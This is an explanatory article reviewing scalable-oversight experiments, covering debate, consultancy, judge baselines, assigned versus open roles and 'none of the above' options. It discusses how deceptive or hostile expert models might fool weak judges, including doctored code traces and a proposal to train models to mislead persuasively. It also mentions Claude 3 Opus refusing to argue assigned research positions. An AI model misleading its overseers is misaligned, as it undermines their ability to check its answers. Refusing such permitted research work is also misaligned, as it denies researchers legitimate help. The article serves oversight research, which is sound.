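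Models sometimes seem to infer the missing question from the answer options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The first is a shortcut, while the second shows some of the reasoning the test was meant to measure. The distinction matters less in an oversight experiment, because either way the judge would have found the answer without a debate.

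In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much information the options contain. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the right answer from the options alone and tested it on questions outside its training data.

| Question set | Options | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50 | 83 |
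| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 |

TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. Its first version had several wrong answers per question, and models could find the right answer by looking for the odd one out. The second version has a single wrong answer to prevent this, but Chandak and colleagues still reached 83% from the wording of the options alone. An experimenter who used those questions with 50% as the baseline could credit a debate with 33 points that a judge could have scored without it.

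Training makes these cues easier to use. The same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before training and 41% afterwards. A judge trained on debates could learn such cues too, so researchers need to train the blind judge in the same way, as Radhakrishnan did.

Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone doesn't stop other models from answering remaining questions that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognise the first as legal wording without reading the question.

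Ovcharov dropped every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same questions, also from the options alone. Most of the 18 models not used in the filtering scored within about three percentage points of guessing after Ovcharov corrected for their tendency to favour certain letters. Researchers therefore have to measure the options-only score again whenever they change the judge or the set of questions. Instead of dropping questions, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes mixing plausible answers from neighbouring questions into the options.

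### Baselines for an essay or a program

A judge who reads an essay or a program already sees all of it, so there is no separate story to hide from them. The nearest equivalent to a blind judge is an *answer-only judge*, who sees the task and the output but no arguments about it. Elasky and colleagues use this baseline for programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The ceiling also needs a substitute, which might be the results of thorough tests for a program or the verdict of experts for an essay.

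An answer-only judge can still check the answer. Someone reading the median function from earlier could work through it with four numbers, or notice that it crashes on an empty list. The baseline therefore rises with the judge's skill, and the arguments have to make up for a lack of skill rather than a missing text, which may be harder. On the hidden stories, Khan and colleagues' model judge did better with the debaters' quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Much of the benefit seems to have come from showing the judge the right passages.

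Khan and colleagues also tested debate on MMLU questions, where there was no text to hide from the judge. With GPT-4 debaters, a Claude 2 judge did no better than it did alone. With newer models, Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on consultancy in three of five pairings, even though the judge could see the full problem and answer.

An answer-only judge could also score well without checking anything, if good outputs tend to be better written. An experimenter can test this by adding a judge that sees only style, such as a classifier given just an output's length, layout and tone. Such features influence verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments when it judged Khan and colleagues' debates. In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, every ten extra words in an argument made people about one percentage point more likely to choose its answer. If the style judge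 agrees with the experts as often as the answer-only judge does, the answer-only judge may not be checking the content.

With programs, an experimenter can make style nearly useless for telling good answers from bad ones. Replacing `values.sort()` with `values = sorted(values)` in the median function stops it from rearranging the caller's list, but barely changes how the code looks. A judge relying only on style would have to guess which version was better, so a set of such pairs would leave plenty of room to measure whether arguments help. This is harder with essays, because correcting a bad argument usually means rewriting the prose around it.

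The simplest baseline is to accept every output. If 10% of outputs are flawed, this rule is 90% accurate even though it finds no flaws, while the earlier judge with a d′ of 1 and a midway threshold is only 69% accurate. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by using macro-F1. For flawed outputs, F1 combines the share of rejected outputs that are flawed with the share of flawed outputs that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for sound outputs.

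Accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.95 on sound outputs and zero on flawed ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. The judge with a d′ of 1 gets 0.80 and 0.31, for a higher macro-F1 of 0.56. If the judge gives marks instead of verdicts, the equivalent of accepting everything is giving every essay the average mark.

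## Debaters who are assigned an answer

If you ask two capable models for the median of [3, 1, 2, 4], both will say 2.5 and have nothing to debate. Most experimenters avoid this by giving the models *assigned roles*, telling one to argue for 2.5 and the other for 2, whatever they believe. A model in an *open role* picks the answer it will defend.

When the experimenter assigns one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, the debaters always disagree and exactly one of them is right. In consultancy, assigning answers lets the experimenter run each question twice, as Kenton and colleagues did, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores exactly 50%, and so does a judge who never does.

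### Why the even split is disputed

A consultant that is assigned the wrong answer half the time is unlike any chatbot people would choose to use. Elasky and colleagues argue that making a consultant defend answers it would not endorse artificially weakens consultancy. Kenton and colleagues also think the even split between right and wrong answers probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

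A made-up example shows how much the split matters. Suppose a model picks the right answer to 90% of questions. As a consultant, it convinces the judge 90% of the time when it defends a right answer and 70% of the time when it defends a wrong one. In a debate, where an opponent challenges it, those rates fall to 80% and 40%.

| Protocol | Model's answer is right (%) | Judge's accuracy when it is right (%) | Judge's accuracy when it is wrong (%) | Judge's overall accuracy (%) |
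|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 50 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Open consultancy | 90 | 90 | 30 | 84 |
| Debate | 90 | 80 | 60 | 78 |

Judges are 18 points more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, but six points less accurate than with open consultancy, although the consultant is equally persuasive in both kinds of consultancy. A judge who always accepted the model's answer would be right 90% of the time, more often than judges using any of the three protocols.

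Debate helps the judge catch more wrong answers here, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 100 wrong. The judge accepts 70 of those wrong answers after an open consultancy and 40 after a debate. But the judge also rejects more right answers after a debate, 180 compared with 90 after an open consultancy.

### Letting the model choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed that researchers compare debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer instead of being assigned one. As Roger defines them, both kinds of consultancy train an expert model by rewarding it according to how likely the judge thinks its answer is to be right, and their training differs only in who picks the answer. Once an open consultant is trained, its user takes whatever answer it picks and doesn't need the judge again.

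Roger had in mind an expert that may be working against its users. If right answers are easier to argue for than wrong ones, even such an expert gets the most reward by choosing the right answer, because its reward depends on convincing the judge. Roger argues that if right answers are not easier to argue for, the judge can't do better than chance with a consultant that is assigned an answer either.

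Roger also used toy models to show that open consultancy can beat debate. In one, the judge's reaction to each argument is noisy. Suppose that arguments for right answers average 0.60 for persuasiveness and arguments for wrong answers average 0.55, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each score. A debate compares one argument of each kind, so by the earlier formula for two-way choices, the right answer wins only about 57% of the time. An open consultant cannot predict the noise, so its best policy is to pick and defend the right answer on every question.

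Another toy model has a judge who reads only Spanish and an expert who doesn't know this. The expert has to support its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, most of them not in Spanish. In most debates, the judge can't read either side's quotations and has to guess. An open consultant still does best by always picking the right answer, because the judge will sometimes understand the evidence.

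Assigned roles can also discourage a model from showing its working. Suppose the question is whether a long calculation gives a particular result. A model assigned an answer gains little by doing the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result would contradict that answer. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the answer it supports.

One commenter on Roger's post objected that the toy models treat an argument as equally persuasive in every protocol. Someone could argue plausibly that √3 is rational, and also that it is irrational. A judge might accept both arguments after seeing each alone, but could accept only one after seeing them together, and the comparison might expose the mistake. The commenter added that if wrong answers are more persuasive, a hostile open consultant will defend a wrong answer every time, whereas an assigned consultant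 has to defend the right answer half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy with very capable systems, but thought only experiments could show when and on which tasks.

Julian Michael, whose experiments introduced consultancy, replied that the even split was meant to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each protocol, not to be a practical way of getting answers. A judge who already knows that a model is usually right can score well by deferring to it, and has less left to learn. On Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score, where "50-50" earns −1, a judge who starts with a justified 90% confidence in the model averages −0.47 before hearing any arguments. That leaves less room for two protocols to differ, so any difference is harder to detect.

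Michael also pointed out that debaters, like consultants, can choose their answers. A model trained to win debates would pick the answer most likely to win and argue for it against the next most likely one. So the fair comparisons are between open consultancy and *open debate*, in which a debater picks its answer, and between assigned consultancy and assigned debate.

Roger accepted that assigned consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for people developing debate, but argued that people who want the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with its strongest alternative. Disagreements about the right baseline mostly disappear once the purpose is specified. The even split can show whether a second debater helps the judge, but not whether someone who now relies on a single model's answers would do better with a debate.

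### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest test of assigned roles, using 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks. They used models that are now old. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge. One was QuALITY and another was BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and gave only the debaters an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks hid nothing: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA without the explanations, school maths problems and logic puzzles. The ninth asked college-level questions about images, which the judge could see.

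Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Each debater wrote four versions of every turn and used the one that Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with the judge answering alone from the question and the two options. That result depended on whether the task had a hidden text.

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, text hidden | Debate compared with judge alone, nothing hidden |
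|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5's gain on the tasks with nothing hidden was barely statistically significant (p = 0.037), and debate made no clear difference on the image questions. Where debate helped, every judge did even better when it could read the hidden text itself. So debate reliably helped when it gave judges facts they lacked, but there is little evidence here that it made up for a lack of skill.

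Some of the details support this. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, which suggests the judges gained little from hearing debaters answer each other. Using the first version of each turn instead of the best of four also made little difference. When judges reasoned step by step before deciding, they did no better and sometimes did worse.

To find out why judges failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case. The other 12 were about TruthfulQA questions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had interpreted them in a way that supported its answer. Exactly one debater is guaranteed to be right only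 if the question is unambiguous, and a debater assigned the wrong answer has a reason to look for an interpretation that makes it right.

Kenton and colleagues also had five debaters of different strengths argue against one another. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer, as Roger's argument for open consultancy requires. But developers had trained these models partly to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

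### Open roles without new debates

To compare open roles, Kenton and colleagues reused the arguments from the assigned roles. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and recorded its answer. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had defended that answer. For open debate, they kept all the debates and treated the debater defending that answer as the one who had chosen its side. Its opponent still had to defend the other answer.

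Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer to 88% of the questions about a text that it could read but the judge could not, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges accepted its wrong answers about as often as its right ones. In open debate, they accepted its right answers slightly less often than in open consultancy but rejected many more of its wrong ones.

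The made-up table shows the same pattern, and in both cases debate didn't have the higher overall accuracy. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate in training, where each wrong answer that a judge accepts teaches the model to repeat its mistake.

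The evidence about mistakes comes from few questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the wrong answer on about 46 questions with a hidden text, 102 text questions with nothing hidden and 37 image questions.

The comparison did reveal a weakness of the even split that is unrelated to its 50% starting point. Judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a model's own mistakes are mostly on hard questions, whereas assignment spreads wrong answers evenly over easy and hard ones. The even split therefore gives the judge more wrong answers than a real system would, but they are easier to catch.

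The reused arguments come from consultants who were told which answer to defend, so the results can't show how a model would behave if it could choose the answer it expected to be easiest to convince the judge of. Roger's proposal depends on that behaviour, and testing it would require training a consultant to persuade.

The results also changed when Kenton and colleagues corrected an error. They had first selected the consultancies using the weak judge's own answers instead of the consultant's. Once they fixed this, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro answering alone, as you would expect if they mostly deferred to it.

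### Models that argue badly for wrong answers

An assigned role is useful only if the model plays it well. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes two small pilots at New York University in which models often played their roles poorly. The researchers wanted a large gap in expertise between judges and debaters, so they hired five people who couldn't program to judge what a Python function would return for a given input. The judges chose between the real output and a plausible wrong one written by GPT-4. In each pilot, each judge saw two debates and two consultancies, all drawn from the same four questions.

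| | First pilot: easier questions, GPT-4 Turbo | Second pilot: harder questions, Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Each cell had only ten verdicts, so the differences between debate and consultancy are weak evidence that one works better than the other. Surprisingly, people who knew no programming did well against a consultant that was often trying to mislead them.

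The transcripts show why. One function counts how many sentences in a text begin with the word "I", so it returns 0 for "Hello world". A consultant who was assigned the answer 1 claimed that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. The judge kept asking for evidence, got none and chose 0. In a debate about another function, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

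Both wrong verdicts after debates in the first pilot were on the same question. Its function looks like a standard way of writing a number in another base, but it subtracts the base at a step where it should divide by it. Eight in base 3 is 22, but the function returns 222. The options were 22 and 222, so a debater assigned the wrong answer could argue for the one that seems more natural.

For the second pilot, the researchers switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to take part if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. They removed the hints, but on easy questions it still often refused or switched sides and argued for the right answer. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the debater with the right answer then made more mistakes too. The researchers also gave the models step-by-step records of what the code did, with a doctored version for the side defending the wrong answer, but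 this helped only slightly.

In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 66% when the consultant defended it and 88% when the consultant argued against it. The judges seem to have noticed when consultants were arguing for the wrong answer, though the overall average of 70% implies that there were only two such consultants. The score of nine out of ten therefore comes mostly from judges believing consultants who were right.

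Rein dropped the project in this form but did not count the result as evidence against debate. The experiment was supposed to imitate an AI system that could easily fool its judge, and a consultant that rarely fools anyone can't represent such a system. Rein suggested that researchers might first have to train models to mislead people persuasively.

Even when a model cooperates, it may argue better for one side than for the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this on subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked each model which position it preferred, then had it argue for or against that position. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they preferred, although raters judged the arguments against it to be of higher quality. If the same is true of factual questions, a debater assigned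 an answer it thinks is wrong would be at a disadvantage. A judge could then often choose correctly by noticing which debater sounds less committed, but this would not work if the model believed the wrong answer it was defending.

### When models bring their own answers

Researchers can avoid assigning answers by using questions on which models already disagree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of models answer hard multiple-choice questions separately, then kept 620 cases in which the two answers differed and one was right. The judges were much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

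| What the judge saw | Judge's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6 |
| A debate in which neither model could change its answer | 49.2 |
| A separate case from each model, with no interaction | 57.0 |
| A discussion in which the models could change their answers | 62.1 |

In the discussions, the models worked together to find the point their disagreement depended on. They eventually agreed in at least 96% of cases on every question set, sometimes on the wrong answer. Once they agreed, the judge had little left to decide, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases.

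A judge who always followed the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than the average for any of the protocols. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, so their result is not evidence about deceptive models. They needed an answer key to find the cases in which exactly one model was right. Someone checking whether a new program works has no such key and can't select cases this way.

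Models that write their own answers often agree. In an experiment published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had pairs of models from the GPT-5 family write programs. Both programs were correct in 82% of rounds, so in those rounds neither model had a mistake to expose in the other's program. Elasky and colleagues later stopped having two models each propose an answer, because models judged only on the quality of their own answers have no reason to engage with each other's.

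*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) uses a toy experiment to show how agreement between debaters can also ruin the judge's evidence. Two players see a whole image of a handwritten digit, divided into 36 cells, and show a judge only four of them. The first player names a digit. In one version of the game, the second player then names a digit too, and each player tries to get the judge to find its own digit more likely than the other's. If the first player says 7 and is clearly right, the second player's best move is also to say 7. Neither player can then win or lose, so neither has a reason to prefer that the judge see some cells rather than others.

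In the two-turn version of this game, a judge who saw only the revealed cells identified 58% of the digits, compared with 61% for a judge shown random cells. When the second player named its digit only after all the cells were visible, the judge identified 88%. The second player could still end up agreeing with the first, but until then it had a reason to look for cells that suggested a different digit.

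Two answers can also differ only in ways that don't matter. Suppose two models write median functions that both leave the caller's list in its original order and handle an empty list sensibly, but one has a clearer error message. If only the winner of the debate gets a reward, each model has a reason to exaggerate the importance of error messages. The judge's choice would then give almost no information about whether either function is fit for use.

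For a single program or essay, it may make more sense to have a *proposer* write it and a *critic* assess whether it is right and explain why. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic could agree with the proposer. In the discussion of the post in June 2026, Michael objected that this was no longer adversarial debate but a "scaffolded grader", meaning a model that helps the judge with marking. Michael thought research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case.

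Elasky accepted that the format was collaborative and said the team wanted to test both kinds. Without assigned answers, there is also no even split between right and wrong answers. A judge who always agreed with the proposer in their experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, would have been right 60.8% of the time, and this baseline depends on the proposer and the set of tasks.

A critic that is free to agree also needs an incentive not to agree too easily. Elasky described a rule for future training in which one model gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything. This would discourage a critic from approving bad work, but someone would have to identify the bad work that both models had approved.

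## When none of the answers is right

In a two-option question, the experimenter guarantees that one of the answers is correct, which simplifies the judge's reasoning.

### What the guarantee does

Let A be the hypothesis that the first answer is right, B the hypothesis that the second is right, and E everything the judge has seen, including any arguments. Bayes' rule says how the judge should compare the two:

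P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The judge starts with odds between answers A and B and multiplies them by how many times better the evidence fits A than B. In a two-option question, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the odds are all the judge needs. If the odds come out at four to one in favor of A, then A is 80% likely to be right.

Let N be the hypothesis that neither answer is right. The guarantee sets P(N) to zero. Without it, odds of four to one between the answers could mean 80% and 20%, but they could also mean 8% and 2%, with a 90% chance that both answers are wrong. To tell these cases apart, the judge has to estimate how often both models fail and how likely they would be to argue this well if both were wrong. A judge who knows less than the models has little basis for either estimate.

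Elimination relies on the guarantee too, and the same reasoning shows how much. Suppose a debater conclusively refutes the first answer, and could have done so whether or not the second was right. If the judge began by thinking the two answers equally likely, the result depends on P(N):

| Chance of "neither" before the refutation (%) | Chance that the second answer is right after it (%) |
|---|---|
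| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 82 |
| 50 | 33 |

The refutation in the last row is as good as the one in the first row, but the judge should now expect the second answer to be wrong too.

When models write their own answers, both answers may be right or both may be wrong. If both are right, little harm is done because the judge can safely endorse either. In a *both-wrong case*, even a perfect judge endorses a wrong answer if it has to pick one. If a model is right 70% of the time and two copies of it make mistakes independently, both are wrong in 9% of rounds, so the perfect judge scores 91%. If the copies always fail on the same questions, both are wrong in 30% of rounds and the perfect judge scores 70%.

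Models often choose one of two options even when both are wrong. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. A model did well if it pointed out the problem or gave the real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, scored 100% on sums with one right option but almost never objected when both were wrong. A warning that the answer might be missing raised Claude's rate of objecting to 99%, while GPT-4o's stayed below 1%. The prompt told the models to reply only with A or B, so some of their wrong choices reflected obedience rather than error. But experimenters usually give judges the same instruction.

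### A judge who can fail both

In a February 2026 experiment, Elasky and Nakasako removed both the guarantee that one answer is correct and the forced choice between answers. The debaters wrote their own solutions and chose their own positions, and the judge could pass both solutions or fail both. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini in one pairing, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B in the other.

They used programming tasks and ARC-AGI puzzles, which test visual and logical reasoning. The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench+, their repaired version of an existing benchmark, which uses automatic tests to check whether a program is correct. The puzzles were much harder for the models. Both GPT-5-mini solutions were correct in 82% of programming rounds but only 44% of puzzle rounds, and for Qwen3-8B the figures were 67% and 6%.

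Some rounds had two proposers, each with a solution. Others had one proposer, and in the debate version a critic discussed that proposer's solution. Two rounds of simultaneous speeches followed. In consultancy, the proposers defended their solutions but nobody replied. Elasky and Nakasako also ran versions in which the judge saw the solutions without speeches, and one in which the judge had to solve the task alone.

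The 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy covered every combination of two kinds of task, two model pairings, one or two proposers, and one or four drafts of each speech. Debate gave less accurate verdicts in 11 comparisons, tied in four and gave more accurate verdicts in one. With two proposers, debate was significantly worse in six of the eight comparisons and no different in the other two.

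The largest difference was in *false acceptance*, where the judge endorses a wrong solution. On programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both proposed programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate.

Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right, even though the rules allow "neither". This may not fully explain the result. A judge who picked exactly one winner whenever both programs were wrong would accept half of the wrong programs in those rounds, well below 90%. The judge probably often passed both, which fits preliminary data in which judges leaned towards calling both solutions correct.

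The speeches rarely improved the verdicts. Compared with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the programs, two-proposer consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of the changes under debate, 76% made the verdict worse, so debate worsened about 16% of all verdicts and improved at most 5%.

In nearly all conditions, judges who saw no speeches did as well as or better than judges who saw them. On programming, the judges without speeches were significantly more accurate than judges in either form of debate. They also did better than judges who had to solve the tasks alone, so seeing a stronger model's solution helped, but hearing the model defend it added no measurable benefit.

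Debate did better on the puzzles when the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one. With one GPT-5-mini proposer, this put debate ahead:

| Accuracy of verdicts on ARC-AGI (%) | One draft | Best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6 | 80.1 |
| Consultancy | 78.0 | 75.0 |

Picking the best draft cut false acceptance in these debates by 14.7 points but barely changed it in consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that selection helped debate more because debate speeches vary more in quality, and that training debaters might therefore help too. But on programming with one proposer, selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate. Selection is also only a rough substitute for training, because it can't change the solution that the speeches defend.

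### When the tests are wrong

Part of the 90% may not be the judge's fault. A case counts as both-wrong when both programs fail the tests, and some of the tests were faulty. In one task, a program had to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and the test failed both. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

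Elasky and Nakasako had found broken tests in 171 of the original 1,140 tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. Repairing them raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reviewed the original tasks again and found at least one problem in 646 of them. They attributed the 90% figure to faulty tests and descriptions rather than to a weakness of debate. *When does debate help a weak judge* explains that they dropped the benchmark from their later experiments because of its labels.

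The judge accepted three times as many failing programs after a debate as it did without speeches. Faulty tests alone can't explain that difference, so the arguments must have changed some of its verdicts. But if a program was sound and only the test was wrong, the judge was right to accept it. Some of the apparent damage could therefore be debate correcting wrong rejections, and nobody has measured how much.

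The puzzles have exact answers and don't depend on tests of this kind. Only eight of the 16 comparisons were on programming, so at least three of the 11 that debate lost were on puzzles. That supports the conclusion that debate didn't help these judges, but not the claim that it triples false acceptance.

### Adding a "neither" option

The obvious remedy is to let the judge answer "neither", but after finding the better answer, the judge then also has to decide whether it is good enough, which a forced choice doesn't require.

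In the earlier model of a judge's impressions, allowing the judge to say "neither" makes the task harder. Suppose a judge with d′ = 2 picks the answer with the higher impression, but says "neither" if that impression is below a threshold t. When one answer is right, the judge is correct only if that answer's impression is the higher of the two and also above t. When both are wrong, the judge is correct only if both impressions fall below t, which has probability Φ(t)².

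| Threshold | Judge picks the right answer when there is one (%) | Judge says "neither" when both are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (forced choice) | 92 | 0 |
| 0 | 91 | 25 |
| 1 | 81 | 71 |
| 2 | 50 | 96 |

A low threshold barely reduces accuracy when one answer is right, but it misses most cases where both are wrong. Whether a higher threshold improves overall accuracy depends on how common those cases are. If both answers are wrong in 5% of rounds and one is right in the rest, a threshold of 1 lowers overall accuracy from 88% to 81%. If both are wrong in 30% of rounds, it raises accuracy from 64% to 78%.

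People also find it difficult to reject every option. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. They also compare the problem to police line-ups, where witnesses tend to pick someone even if the culprit isn't there.

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions after replacing the right answer with "none of the above". Scores fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from 90.8% to 65.7%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, scores stayed close to normal, so the phrase alone didn't cause the drop.

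The drop was smallest in mathematics and largest in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem and then see that it isn't listed, whereas in ethics it has to weigh the options against one another. This is a problem for oversight, because judges need help mainly with questions they can't work out independently.

Other experiments from 2025 found the same pattern. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on MMLU, well below the score from guessing, while the newer o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%. The researchers think models may have learned from ordinary tests that "none of the others" is usually wrong. In Bayesian terms, those models would start with too low a value for P(N). In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and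 colleagues (2025) had a clinician check 68 altered medical questions and found drops of 9 to 38 points across six models.

These tests penalise only one kind of mistake, though, because "none" is the right answer to every altered question. A model that always chose it would score 100%. When Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with a "none" option, its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was wrong.

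Newer models still choose wrong options when they could decline. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from ten-option maths questions and let models abstain. They told the models that a wrong choice would lose a point and that they should abstain if no option was valid. On questions that each model had consistently answered correctly in their original form, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19%. The rates were 13% for GPT-5-mini and 16% for GPT-5-nano, the debater and judge in Elasky and Nakasako's experiment. Without the explicit instruction about invalid options, both models' rates rose to about 23%.

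Changing the penalty for a wrong choice made almost no difference. A correct answer earned four points and abstaining earned none, so with a one-point penalty, a model gains on average by choosing any option that is more than 20% likely to be right. Halving the penalty lowers this threshold to 11%, and doubling the penalty raises it to 33%. GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices stayed at about 13% throughout. Either the models didn't adjust their thresholds to the penalty, or they were so confident in these wrong choices that adjusting the thresholds didn't change them.

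A model may abstain often without being good at noticing that the right answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 questions from Arctic research. The right answer was sometimes replaced with another wrong one, and every question had an option to abstain.

| Abstentions (%) | Right answer present | Right answer absent |
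|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Astra does far better than Sol on questions with no right answer, mostly because it abstains more readily on any question. Its abstention rates with and without a right answer correspond to a d′ of only about 0.3. Across the eight models, removing the right answer raised abstentions by five points on average. The questions concern findings from individual papers, so a model that doesn't know the finding has good reason to abstain whether or not the right answer is listed. No expert checked the questions, and some of the answer labels may be wrong.

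How the experimenter offers a "none" option also affects how often models use it. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, models could answer "none" to questions about QuALITY stories. In one version, they matched several questions to a shared list of answers, and only the instructions mentioned "none". In the other, each question had its own list with "none of these" printed on it. When no option was right, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still chose an answer for 70% of questions in the shared-list version and 24% in the printed version. When there was a right option, it declined 5% of questions in the shared-list version and 16% in the printed version. The printed version reduced wrong answers for all eleven models and increased unnecessary refusals for ten of them. The shared list may account for some of the difference, because it gave models more plausible wrong answers to choose from.

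Even a judge with a well-placed threshold needs to know what "neither" means. Suppose one median function rearranges the caller's list, and another doesn't but crashes when the list is empty. Both return the correct median for any ordinary list. Whether the judge should fail them both depends on what the program is for and how much each flaw matters, and the experimenter has to decide that before anyone can score the verdict.

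## Making convincing wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions come with wrong answers, but to test a judge on essays, programs or plans, experimenters have to find or make bad ones and know for certain that they are bad.

The test needs both good and bad work, because a judge who sees only one kind can score 100% by approving or rejecting everything. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 models to review code that describes hardware circuits. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the faulty designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the sound designs and Haiku rejected 1.8%, so Haiku was a much better judge. Mahmud could measure this because every faulty design had a sound counterpart written for the same specification.

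Crude errors, like easy distractors, are of little use because they leave a debate or a critic little room to improve on the score the judge would get alone.

### Wrong options and genuine mistakes

Experts can write distractors that reflect a particular mistake. For example, 1.5 is a good distractor for the median of [3, 1, 2, 4] because you get it by averaging the middle two numbers without sorting the list first. Experts in each field wrote the wrong options in GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

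A plausible wrong option is much easier to write than a plausible wrong solution, though, because the steps of a solution also have to look right. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts revised step-by-step solutions that argued for wrong options on 198 GPQA questions, aiming to fool non-experts who could search the internet. The researchers had to change the options of 19 questions, most often because the experts couldn't construct a good enough argument for the existing ones.

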